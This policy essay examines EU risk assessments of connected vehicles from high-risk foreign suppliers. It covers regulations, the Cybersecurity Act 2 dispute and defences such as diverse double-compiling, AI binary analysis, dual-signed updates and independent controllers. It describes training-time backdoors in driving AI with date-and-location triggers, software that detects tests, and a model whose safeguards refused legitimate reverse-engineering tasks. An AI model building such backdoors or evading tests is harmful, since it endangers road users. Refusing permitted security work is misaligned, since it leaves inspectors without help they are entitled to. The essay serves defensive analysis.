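| Suppliers | A hostile state puts pressure on a carmaker, or on a component maker |

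These scores are judgements, because there is no series of state-ordered attacks on fleets to count. The group's scoring method is in an internal document, and the published assessment does not translate "medium" into a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the experts thought an attack had a 1% or a 20% chance of happening within ten years. The cut-off for top risks is also relative. They were the risks with the highest combination of scores, so there would have been some even if every score had been lower.

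None of the 14 top risks is mainly about stealing data. The experts gave data collection by high-risk suppliers a lower impact score because it is already happening. This reasoning is odd, since that should raise its likelihood and need not make it less harmful. The NIS Cooperation Group warns that the practice still endangers EU security. The low ranking of espionage is therefore weak evidence that it matters less than sabotage. Chinese regulators evidently give data more weight, since most of their rules for foreign cars are about it.

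### Fleet sabotage and altered training

In the two supplier scenarios, a "hostile third country" makes a company under its jurisdiction put hidden, malicious hardware, software, updates or settings into its products to manipulate a fleet physically. The company may be the carmaker or a direct supplier, such as a maker of control units or sensors, or a cloud provider. The group considers both scenarios more dangerous when combined with an over-the-air update.

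The state might instead plant a backdoor in driver assistance or automated driving software during training, so that it misbehaves abroad. The vehicle could misread the road in certain situations, or be used as a weapon at a chosen moment or on command. If being in Europe were the only trigger, European test drives would probably set off the backdoor, so a careful attacker would add a second condition, such as a date.

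The group knows of no recorded attack directly on a vehicle's AI, but its experts considered one plausible. It says such an attack would be hard to prove or to trace to anyone.

There is more evidence of attacks on other systems. In 2015 researchers took remote control of a car's steering and brakes, and the maker recalled 1.4 million vehicles. In 2024 a researcher needed only a Kia's number plate to locate the car, unlock its doors and start its engine. Both cases involved outsiders exploiting vulnerabilities rather than suppliers using their own access.

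Many manufacturers advertise remote control as protection against theft. The group lists services from Stellantis, Nissan and BMW that can lock the engine or stop the car from starting again. It also cites the Oslo bus test and the farm machines disabled in Ukraine.

### Why an unlikely event ranks so high

The NIS Cooperation Group considers it unlikely that a manufacturer would abuse its access, because of the legal consequences and the damage to its reputation. It is less confident about high-risk suppliers. A government that orders an attack need not care about the company's sales, and a company with links to a foreign military may be unable to refuse. The group calls such an attack a "black swan", an event that is not very likely but would cause deaths and extensive damage.

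This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because an unlikely but very large harm can carry a greater expected loss than a common but minor fault. But the calculation needs at least a rough probability, and a single score does not separate the likelihood in peacetime from the likelihood in war. That difference matters to anyone choosing a bus that will run for 14 years.

The tractor and bus examples don't show how often a state would force a supplier to disable its customers' vehicles, so they can't provide the missing number.

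### UN Regulations 155 and 156

A carmaker needs type approval before it can sell a new model in the EU. It builds prototypes, which are tested against the safety, environmental and production rules. If the model passes, a national authority issues a certificate that every member state accepts. As part of this process, the EU applies two UN regulations on cybersecurity and software updates.

UN Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to run a cybersecurity management system, an organised way of finding and reducing risks from development until long after the sale. They must assess threats, monitor vulnerabilities, plan how to respond to incidents and manage risks from their suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes false sensor data, such as a LiDAR signal that indicates an obstacle where there is none.

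UN Regulation 156 requires a similar system for updates, and assessors must recheck that system at least every three years. The manufacturer must sign its updates, track versions, protect the update servers and be able to return a vehicle to a safe state if an update fails. It must also keep records that an auditor can follow.

The NIS Cooperation Group concludes that type approval addresses many of the top risks, including outsiders tampering with an update, if companies apply the rules properly.

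The gap appears when the manufacturer is the attacker because, according to the group's experts, the manufacturer itself verifies the content of its updates. If a government ordered a carmaker to disable its vehicles' motors on a certain date, the engineers could give the update a version number, sign it, test it on a few cars with the clock set to an earlier date, and send it out in stages. The sabotage would be illegal, but the records could still look orderly to an auditor a year later, because the attack would have followed the procedure being audited.

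A European carmaker that buys parts from a high-risk supplier can at least test the parts' software before passing it on, unless the supplier has its own connection to the vehicle or runs the carmaker's servers.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, does not fill the gap either, because it excludes vehicles on the grounds that Regulation 155 already covers them. It applies only to some components sold separately. The EU's privacy law limits transfers of personal data, but information about traffic flows or the condition of a fleet does not always count as personal data.

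Type approval was designed mainly for traffic safety, and the group doubts that the bodies applying it have the resources to handle state-backed threats. This doubt seems right, and more thorough audits of management systems would not solve the problem. Someone other than the manufacturer would have to check what an update does, or the buyer would have to limit what the update can access.

### The group's recommendations

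The group wants the Commission and the member states to find "proportionate measures" that reduce dependence on high-risk suppliers. It gives priority to driving computers, connectivity, and control systems that can receive remote updates. The recommendation is broader than the US rule, since the assessment's categories include driver assistance, battery systems, trucks and buses. It is also much less specific, because the group does not say which products governments should restrict or by when.

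It also asks the Commission for guidelines on storing sensitive non-personal data locally, based on reciprocity. Carmakers should strengthen the security of their servers and tell customers more clearly what data their vehicles produce. Member states should share information about incidents and make sure they have the legal power to restrict or exclude suppliers.

For this last task, the group refers governments to a toolbox that it adopted for digital supply chains in every sector. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) describes it as a common approach to identifying, assessing and reducing the risks. The Commission published the toolbox on 13 February with the vehicle assessment and a separate assessment of detection equipment. The toolbox recommends using several suppliers and reducing dependence on high-risk ones, much as the EU's 2020 toolbox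 did for 5G. It also contains the criteria for high risk that the vehicle assessment uses.

The assessment opens with a disclaimer that it is advisory and that "high-risk supplier" is only a working concept. A transport authority could cite it when writing a tender, but it places no legal obligations on carmakers. Any general restriction on suppliers would need a law.

### The Commission's plan to name countries

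On 20 January 2026, the European Commission proposed *The Cybersecurity Act 2* (2026), which would replace the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act and create a common system for dealing with high-risk suppliers. It would apply across 18 critical sectors and make mobile operators remove high-risk suppliers from their networks, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Cybersecurity Act 2*.

Under the original draft, the Commission could classify a supplier as high-risk by designating its home country as a cybersecurity concern or by designating the company individually because of the risks it posed. *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal*, a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells, adds that companies controlled by a designated country or company would automatically count as high-risk, much as under the US rule.

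The draft judged countries by their laws and conduct, not the quality of their products. CMS's *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism* lists some of the criteria, including rules that make companies report vulnerabilities to the state in advance, a lack of legal remedies, and state support for hackers. The draft did not name China, but these criteria closely match Western governments' complaints about it. China's 2021 regulation on reporting vulnerabilities fits the first criterion almost exactly.

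According to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 Advances Amid Member States Concerns Over EU Competence* (2026), high-risk suppliers would lose access to EU funding, public procurement and the EU's standard-setting work, and organisations in critical sectors might have to remove equipment they had bought legally. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months after the Commission publishes its list of suppliers to remove these suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

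The effect on vehicles is less certain. Transport is a critical sector, and existing EU cybersecurity law also covers vehicle manufacturing, so the new law could probably restrict which components a European carmaker uses. A public bus company might be unable to buy from a high-risk supplier. But these provisions apply to organisations in critical sectors, so they would not clearly stop a family from buying a Chinese car. To keep such cars off the market, the EU would probably need to change type approval or adopt a separate rule like the American one.

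### Objections from China and from EU governments

China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, sent the Commission its objections on 17 April. It called non-technical risk subjective and arbitrary, and said the draft could violate World Trade Organization (WTO) rules against treating one country's companies worse than another's. It also argued that the EU would be taking over national security decisions that belong to its member states. MOFCOM asked the Commission to delete the provisions on countries and on non-technical risk, and to delete or substantially revise those on high-risk suppliers. It said that if the EU went ahead and discriminated against Chinese companies, China "would have to take corresponding countermeasures".

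China repeated its complaint at a WTO meeting in Geneva in June, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026). In July its trade promotion council asked for rules that are neutral about technology and based on performance (Xinhua, *Chinese business community says proposed EU rules go beyond security needs*, 2026). China's own data tests for cars come close to meeting that standard, but its informal bans on Teslas at sensitive sites did not.

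Like the product tests that companies proposed for the US rule, a performance standard can detect careless engineering but not a later order to send a harmful update. China's proposal to drop non-technical risk from consideration would therefore exclude the main risk that the vehicle assessment found missing from the present rules.

Some EU governments shared the concern about national powers, though for different reasons. They had earlier supported the principle behind the draft. The Council of the EU (2026), which represents the governments, recalled in a paper on the proposal that it had stressed the importance of non-technical risks, including undue influence by foreign states on suppliers. The disagreement was largely about who should decide. Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial* reported that the supplier rules were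 the most controversial part of the draft when ministers debated it on 9 June. A month later, Tar (2026) reported in *EU govts want revised cybersecurity supply-chain rules to give them more control* that governments wanted a greater role in designating countries and suppliers and in emergency measures.

The Commission answered that separate national rules divide the single market and leave some countries more exposed than others. It argued that only the EU could identify countries of concern effectively. This is a good argument for components, because a vehicle approved in one member state can be sold in all of them. It is less convincing for intelligence, since national agencies hold most of the secret information about suppliers and may not want to share it with 26 other governments.

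### The withdrawal in November

In late November, Politico reported that the governments had abandoned the power to designate countries. They feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, objected that refusing to name high-risk adversaries could reduce the EU's geopolitical influence.

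The retreat was only partial, because the EU would still be able to judge individual companies and to ban or remove equipment it considered dangerous, including Huawei's. It would consider the risks from foreign countries in its security assessments of each sector, without singling out a country. Under the January draft, the Commission or a group of at least three member states could request such an assessment.

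In early December 2026, this is the governments' reported negotiating position, not law. The accounts by Kitson and Le Monde Informatique rely on Politico and do not cite a published text. The Parliament has to agree to the final law, so it could try to restore the country list. Even if it fails, the withdrawal would not show that the governments now consider Chinese suppliers safer, because the reason given for it was fear of trade losses.

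### Naming countries or judging companies

The argument for naming countries is that if the concern is a state's power to give orders to any company under its control, the response should not depend much on which company receives them. A list of countries also works faster, because investigating each Chinese firm separately would take years. During that time, a new supplier could enter the market, and buyers would not know whether its products might later be banned.

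A common list would also give smaller member states some protection. A government that excludes a Chinese bus maker by itself can expect pressure from Beijing, while a decision by the whole EU spreads that pressure across its members. The November retreat shows that this protection is limited, because the governments feared retaliation even though they would have acted together.

Judging companies individually lets officials match restrictions to the danger each one poses. A firm that makes seat heaters with no digital connection is much less dangerous than one that writes brake software, even if both are in Shenzhen. Companies of the same nationality can also differ in ownership, military links and access to vehicles after the sale. Like the US permits, individual assessments give a firm a reason to improve its security. Firms can also challenge individual decisions in court more easily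 if officials have to explain them, although US officials gave no public reasons for their decisions on Volvo and Polestar.

Judging companies individually may differ from naming countries less in practice than in diplomacy. Britain judged Huawei as a company, but its reasons included Chinese law and China's record of cyber attacks. If EU officials apply similar criteria, they will have to assess the risk from Beijing in each case, but they won't have to make a single decision about all Chinese firms.

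The main change is that a supplier can keep selling until officials complete a case against it, whereas a country list would exclude every supplier from a listed country unless officials made an exception. For mobile networks, the 36-month removal period would begin only once the supplier itself was listed, so if the investigation took two years, it could take up to five years in total to remove the last components. For vehicles, each year of delay would also put more of them on the road.

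A short list of countries, applied only to components that can receive remote updates or control a vehicle, would fit the risk better than a ban on everything from one country or a separate inquiry into every firm. Officials could then assess companies individually when deciding on less critical parts and exceptions. But the list would have to name China, which the governments reportedly decided not to do.

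## Ways to verify or contain a rival's software

A government that decides against banning a supplier can still check the supplier's software before use, limit what it can do, or give control of it to a domestic company. These options differ in cost and in whether they address behaviour hidden in the machine at delivery, data exfiltration or harmful updates.

### Reproducible builds

With a reproducible build, an inspector who compiles the supplier's source code gets exactly the installed program, and can confirm the match by comparing two hashes. The supplier has to keep out anything that changes from one build to the next, such as the time of compilation. Britain's inspectors took years to get such a match for a few Huawei products.

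The match should be exact, including timestamps. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, warns that it can be extremely difficult to prove a difference harmless when an adversary may have planned it. Removing a timestamp that differs is usually easier than proving it harmless.

Recreating software from its source code takes little effort if the supplier plans for it from the start, but is harder to arrange later. Wheeler tried to recreate a compiler from Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, and had trouble even with help from Red Hat, its sponsor. The source code was public, but distributors of such systems often compile different parts with different versions of a compiler and do not always record which.

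Wheeler suggests that a trusted organisation, such as a government agency, could check proprietary software and publish only the hashes, so the supplier would not have to publish its code. A workshop could then compare the published hash with that of the program in a car. It would have to read the car's memory directly, because a malicious program could report the published hash instead of its own.

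The method works less well for neural networks. An inspector would have to repeat the whole training run, which is expensive, and might still get slightly different weights, because processors that share the work can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

Even an exact match depends on a trustworthy compiler. In his lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can add code that does not appear in any source code.

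Thompson first changed a compiler so that when it compiled Unix's login program, the program would accept a secret password. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed this change. But a compiler is also a program that has to be compiled, so Thompson added a second change, which recognised the compiler's own source code and inserted both changes into the new compiler. After compiling this version once, he could delete both changes from the source. The source code of both programs would then be clean, but every compiler built with the altered one would still contain the hidden code.

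Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Wheeler (2010) writes in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that Thompson also tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs, which never detected it.

The attack defeats a simple reproducible build. If a carmaker gives inspectors its own altered compiler, they will get the same program as the carmaker, including the hidden function, and the hashes will match.

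Wheeler's answer, which develops an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998, is to bring in a second compiler of different origin. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its source code and *T* the second compiler, and write c(*s*, *X*) for the program that compiler *X* makes from *s*. The inspector compiles twice:

*B*₁ = c(*s*, *T*)

*B*₂ = c(*s*, *B*₁)

*B*₁ will normally differ from *A* byte for byte, because *T* translates the same source into different machine instructions. But *B*₁ should behave as *s* specifies, and so should *A* if it has not been tampered with. Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from the same source, so *B*₂ should match *A* exactly. If *A* contains Thompson's hidden code, *T* is unlikely to insert that code into *B*₁, and without it *B*₂ will differ from *A*.

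The second compiler can be slow or even malicious, as long as it does not contain the same attack. The compilation must also give the same result each time. Inspectors can test this beforehand by checking that *A* reproduces itself when it compiles *s*. Wheeler gave a formal proof and demonstrated the method on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and the widely used GCC.

Diverse double-compiling can detect the compiler attack Thompson described, but it proves only that the source code corresponds to the program. Someone still has to read the source, and programmers hold contests to write harmful code that looks innocent. Wheeler recommends reformatting code automatically before reviewing it and forbidding confusing constructions. These precautions would probably have revealed that Huawei programmers had given an unsafe function a safe function's name, but they are less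 likely to reveal a subtle error in a brake controller's logic.

Chips are harder to check than programs. Two good chips of the same design can have small physical differences, so an inspector cannot demand an exact match. Wheeler also notes that contracts may bar chip designers from seeing the final layout of parts that other companies supply.

### AI that reads finished programs

If the supplier won't provide source code, inspectors must work from the installed program. Dragon Sector needed months to explain the locks in the Polish trains. AI agents can now do some of this work in minutes, although their results in 2026 varied greatly with the model and the task.

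In February 2026, *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* reported a test that Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues designed with Michał Kowalczyk of Dragon Sector. They added hidden functions to open-source network programs, removed the names that help a reader understand the code, and asked AI agents to find the additions. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, succeeded in 49% of the tasks. In one failure, it found the exact instructions that ran commands sent by a stranger, but treated them as part of a normal feature and did not investigate them further.

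The models also reported problems in 28% of the tests on clean programs. If one vehicle program in a thousand contained a hidden function, a scanner with these error rates would raise about 280 false alarms per thousand programs and miss the real case half the time. Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?* lists results for more models, including one that found 46% of the hidden functions without any false alarms.

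Newer models do much better. For *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity*, Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) had experts write 19 new programs, so that none would be in a model's training data. They compiled these into 262 versions and set six tasks for each. Four were games with hidden behaviours that a player could not reach normally, and the agent had to find out how to trigger them. An inspector of a foreign car would have to do something close to this.

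GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, completed an average of 3.57 of the six tasks on the games. OpenAI's stronger GPT-6 Astra solved 82% of the versions for which it gave a result, in 18 minutes and at an average cost of $13.50. But in its public form, it gave no usable result on any of the games or on the firmware, mainly because its safeguards against hacking made it refuse many tasks. Without these safeguards, it fully solved 88% of all versions in a single attempt and 99% in at least one of four attempts. A government that wants to inspect vehicles this way would therefore probably need special access from the developer.

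Suppliers can make their programs harder to read, as many do to protect trade secrets. This cut the average score of GPT-5.6 Sol from 4.69 to 2.50 out of six, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 5.33 to 0.32. GPT-6 Astra lost only 0.10 points, though each point cost 50% more. A supplier can no longer rely on hard-to-read code to hide a function from the strongest models.

The test was easier than a real inspection in two ways. The agents knew the games contained hidden behaviours, while an inspector does not know whether a car contains any. An automatic grader also identified the correct answers, and Spence and colleagues say choosing the right one without a grader is still an open problem. When searching for hidden functions, the lack of a grader matters mostly if the agent finds nothing. An inspector can try a reported trigger on a test car, but an empty report could mean that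 the car is clean or that the agent missed something.

Program size is another obstacle. The 19 programs averaged about 16,900 lines, while large real systems can have millions. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) found that three models matched the best human analysts on two small programs, partly by reading large amounts of code at once. They also measured 4,000 real programs, sorted into groups. Depending on the group, between 1.9% and 39.1% of the programs were too large for a model that can take in a million tokens (short pieces of text), even after conversion to readable code. An agent has to choose which parts of these programs to read and may choose the wrong ones.

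AI may also help inspectors check software without relying on the supplier's source code. Hobbyists who practise "matching decompilation" write new source code for an old video game until it compiles to exactly the original program. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes the administrator of a website for such projects, who says that a moderately large game used to take several people years and that AI now speeds up the work significantly. If inspectors could do the same for a brake controller, they would have source code that they knew matched the installed program, and would not have to trust the maker's version. However, the recovered code would lack the programmers' explanations, and a neural network would still be a long list of numbers, which existing backdoor detectors cannot check reliably.

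### What a million trips can prove

Road testing needs no source code and no cooperation. It can reveal many ordinary faults, and simple arithmetic shows how much confidence it provides.

Suppose a vehicle has the same probability *p* of a dangerous failure on every trip, and one trip does not affect another. The probability of *n* trips in a row without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

If testers see no failures in *n* trials, they can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/*n*. If the rate were higher, they would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

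After a million trips without a dangerous failure, the failure rate could still be three per million. In a city where 100,000 cars each make three trips a day, that rate would mean nearly one dangerous failure a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a hundred million would take 300 million trips without one.

The same rule applies to the AI model that raised no false alarms in Quesma's test. The test has only 33 tasks, so even if all of them had used clean programs, the model's true false-alarm rate could be about 9%.

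Software updates make it harder to test a vehicle over enough trips. A thousand test cars making ten trips a day need 100 days to complete a million trips. If the maker updates its software every month, it will have replaced the tested version three times by then. Testers can still rely somewhat on earlier results if the changes are small, but even a very small change could be harmful.

The bound also assumes that the test trips resemble later trips, and a hidden trigger breaks this assumption. Suppose a program is written to stop every car on 1 March 2028. A billion perfect trips in 2027 would support a bound of three failures per billion trips, which would be correct for that year, but the entire fleet would still stop on 1 March.

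Testers can look for some triggers. They can set the car's clock forward and try every date in the next ten years in about 3,650 runs, or feed it false satellite positions. If the trigger needs both a date and a particular square kilometre of Germany, there are about 1.3 billion combinations. If it needs a secret 128-bit radio message, a tester trying a million messages a second would need about 10²⁵ years to try them all. Wheeler similarly argues that random test programs are extremely unlikely to find a narrowly triggered hidden function in a compiler.

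Testers can record a car's data traffic, but only under the conditions they choose, as in China's certification tests. Road testing is most useful for catching careless engineering, and offers little protection against a supplier that programs its cars to recognise tests, as Volkswagen did.

### A second signature on every update

Coffee (2004), in *Reflections on Thompsons Reflections*, concluded from Thompson's lecture that people should treat important computer systems as untrustworthy and put independent limits on what they can do. For vehicles, the most valuable limit would be on updates, because an inspection at delivery cannot cover them.

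A control unit normally installs any update that carries the maker's valid signature. A government could require a second signature from a domestic authority. Each vehicle would hold two public keys and reject any update without both valid signatures, so neither the maker nor the authority could update it alone. An attacker would have to steal both private keys to forge an update.

Before signing an update, the authority could repeat the build, have an AI agent examine the changes and try the update on test vehicles. Its signature would cover one exact file, so the maker could not secretly send another version to cars outside a ministry. Inspectors would still have to look for instructions that act only in certain cars, since a program can read the vehicle's identification number. The authority would also keep a copy of every version to help investigators after an incident.

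The code that checks the signatures must be in memory that the maker cannot rewrite, or the maker's next update could remove the check. The signature requirement must cover settings, maps and neural-network weights as well as programs. It must also cover remote commands, because the farm machines in Ukraine were locked without new software. The vehicle should also refuse older versions, or an attacker could reinstall one that has both signatures and a known flaw.

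The main drawbacks are that the authority would need engineers who understand many manufacturers' products, and that urgent fixes would be delayed while those engineers reviewed them. If the authority signed updates without reviewing them to save time, the second signature would do little more than create an archive. A second signature also cannot make a supplier deliver a fix it has decided to withhold.

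Staged release needs less expertise. In a fleet of 100,000 cars, the authority might let 1,000 install an update first and the rest a week later. An update that disabled cars immediately would then affect only 1% of the fleet. Like Ruter's plan to hold back incoming signals to its buses, staged release fails if the harmful function waits long enough, which in this example is eight days. It also delays genuine repairs by a week for most owners. The domestic authority or the fleet operator has to control the stages, because a maker planning an attack would not follow its own schedule.

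### An independent controller

Another option is to accept that the driving software may be hostile and to limit what it can do to the car. A small computer from a different supplier would sit between the driving computer and the units that control the motor, brakes and steering. It would check each command against fixed limits, pass on those within the limits and reduce or reject the rest. It would need no mobile connection, and its program could be short enough for engineers to examine thoroughly.

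With this design, the controller does not need to detect why a command is dangerous. A command to drive at 120 kilometres per hour through a town exceeds the limit whether it comes from a hidden function, a model backdoor, a harmful update or an honest mistake.

Choosing the limits is difficult, especially for braking. Suppose the controller allows a car to slow by at most 3 metres per second every second, to prevent sudden stops on a motorway. From 50 kilometres per hour, the car would need about 32 metres to stop after it began to brake, compared with about 12 at a hard but realistic 8 metres per second every second. The limit that protects against sabotage could therefore cause a pedestrian's death. The controller could allow hard braking when its own radar detects an obstacle, but it would then be a second, simpler driving system, with its own expense and errors.

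The controller also cannot stop harm that stays within its limits. If the supplier instructed every car in a city to slow down gently and stop at 8 a.m., each controller would register a normal manoeuvre. It could not safely forbid stopping, because a car should stop when its software fails. Thousands of cars standing on bridges and at junctions could block ambulances and delay a mobilisation. A monitoring centre might detect the pattern, but it could not make the cars move.

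A manual mode would reduce this danger in cars with drivers by letting a person drive slowly without the supplier's driving computer, provided the battery and motor also worked without the supplier's software. It would not help an empty robotaxi. An independent controller also does nothing about cameras and location records, because it handles commands to the wheels, not data sent to a server.

### Domestic hosting and operation

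To control data, a government can require the supplier to keep its servers in the country and have a domestic company run them. The vehicles would send recordings only to those servers, and the supplier's engineers abroad must not be able to log in to them. The domestic company should also decide which updates the servers release, because otherwise the supplier could still change the vehicles' software.

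Hosting data locally is a moderate expense for a large carmaker but a heavy one for a small robot company, which would need separate servers in every country that required it. It also gives the domestic government easier access to the data, as with Tesla's data in Shanghai.

A government can go further and let a domestic company take over the software under a licence. The foreign supplier would hand over its source code, training programs and data. The domestic company would compile the code with its own tools, retrain the neural networks, sign the result with its own key and run the servers. The supplier would then have no connection to the vehicles.

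Of the options short of a ban, this one leaves the supplier with the least power after delivery, but it doesn't remove hidden functions already in the source code. Retraining from scratch on domestic data alone should remove a backdoor planted through the supplier's training examples, but not one built into the network's structure.

The domestic company also needs engineers who can maintain a driving system they did not write. Without them, it will ask the supplier for help whenever something breaks, and the supplier's staff will gradually regain access. Each new version from the supplier brings the original problem back, but a company that declines new versions falls behind competitors. Licensing is therefore more practical for a bus whose software changes rarely than for a robotaxi whose developers improve it every month.

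### Why the United States rejected Kaspersky's offers

A government may reject all measures to verify or contain a rival's software and ban it instead, as the United States did in 2024 with antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The ban relied on the same executive order as the later connected-vehicle rule. Sidley's *U.S. Commerce Department Issues First-of-Its-Kind Determination Banning Certain Software Products and Services* dates the first federal restriction to 2017, when the Department of Homeland Security barred Kaspersky's products from government networks.

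Kaspersky had gone unusually far to win trust. It ran "transparency centres" where customers and governments could examine its source code, and it processed threat data from North American users in Switzerland. In January 2024, after the Commerce Department had proposed the ban, the company offered to change its US operations and staffing and to add further technical safeguards.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) rejected all of Kaspersky's proposed safeguards. It reasoned first that Russian law requires Kaspersky to comply with requests from the FSB, which the company did not dispute. The proposed changes to Kaspersky's US business would still have let employees abroad, including in Russia, access the technical systems. The company's rules on data were internal policies that its managers could change at will, and engineers could get around them by designing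 flaws into the source code.

The bureau also pointed to a danger that no inspection can detect. Antivirus software depends on frequent updates that describe new malware, so Kaspersky could leave chosen customers exposed by delaying their updates, without adding any harmful code. It could also tell Russian hackers which devices ran vulnerable programs. The transparency centres could not prevent either, and the public decision mentions the transparency initiative only in a footnote about where the company stores data.

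Kaspersky had to stop new sales on 20 July 2024 and updates on 29 September. The ban also covers licensing the software for resale and building it into other companies' products. The bureau considered these arrangements more dangerous because customers might not know whose code they were running. An American company therefore could not have kept Kaspersky's products on the market by operating them under licence.

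The bureau based its decision on what Kaspersky could do, not on a public finding that the company had harmed a US customer. It also wrote that none of the proposed measures was "completely effective", a standard that no measure for vehicles could meet either. It kept its detailed assessment of Kaspersky's proposals confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether a stronger offer, such as domestic control over every update, might have been enough.

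Its reasoning is nevertheless convincing for Kaspersky's antivirus software. Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, needs constant updates and is easy to replace with a competitor's product, so a government gains little by accepting even a small risk from it. The balance is different for a bus that works without a connection, gets its updates in a workshop and costs far more to replace. A car that receives new driving software every month is closer to the Kaspersky case.

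### Options and risks

The table assumes that each measure works as its designers intend.

| Option | Hidden behaviour at delivery | Data exfiltration | Harmful update | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducible build with a second compiler | Lets inspectors trust the source they read | Covers the vehicle's code, not the servers | Only if inspectors repeat it for each version | A reader misses disguised code, or the behaviour is in a neural network |
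| AI-assisted reverse engineering | Finds some hidden functions | Finds some code that sends data | Only if inspectors do it before installation | The agent misses something in a large program |
| Road testing | Only if the trigger occurs | Only if testers record the traffic | No | The software behaves well during tests |
| Second signature | No | No | Blocks updates that the authority recognises as harmful | The authority signs without understanding, or the supplier withholds repairs |
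| Staged release | No | No | Limits damage from updates that act at once | The harmful function waits |
| Independent controller | Limits dangerous movements | No | Limits dangerous movements | The whole fleet stops within the limits |
| Domestic hosting | No | Yes, if foreign staff have no access | Only if the domestic company controls releases | Engineers abroad can still log in |
| Domestic operation under licence | Partly, through retraining and review | Yes, if the supplier has no connection | Yes, until the company accepts new code from the supplier | Old hidden functions survive, or the company still needs the supplier's help |
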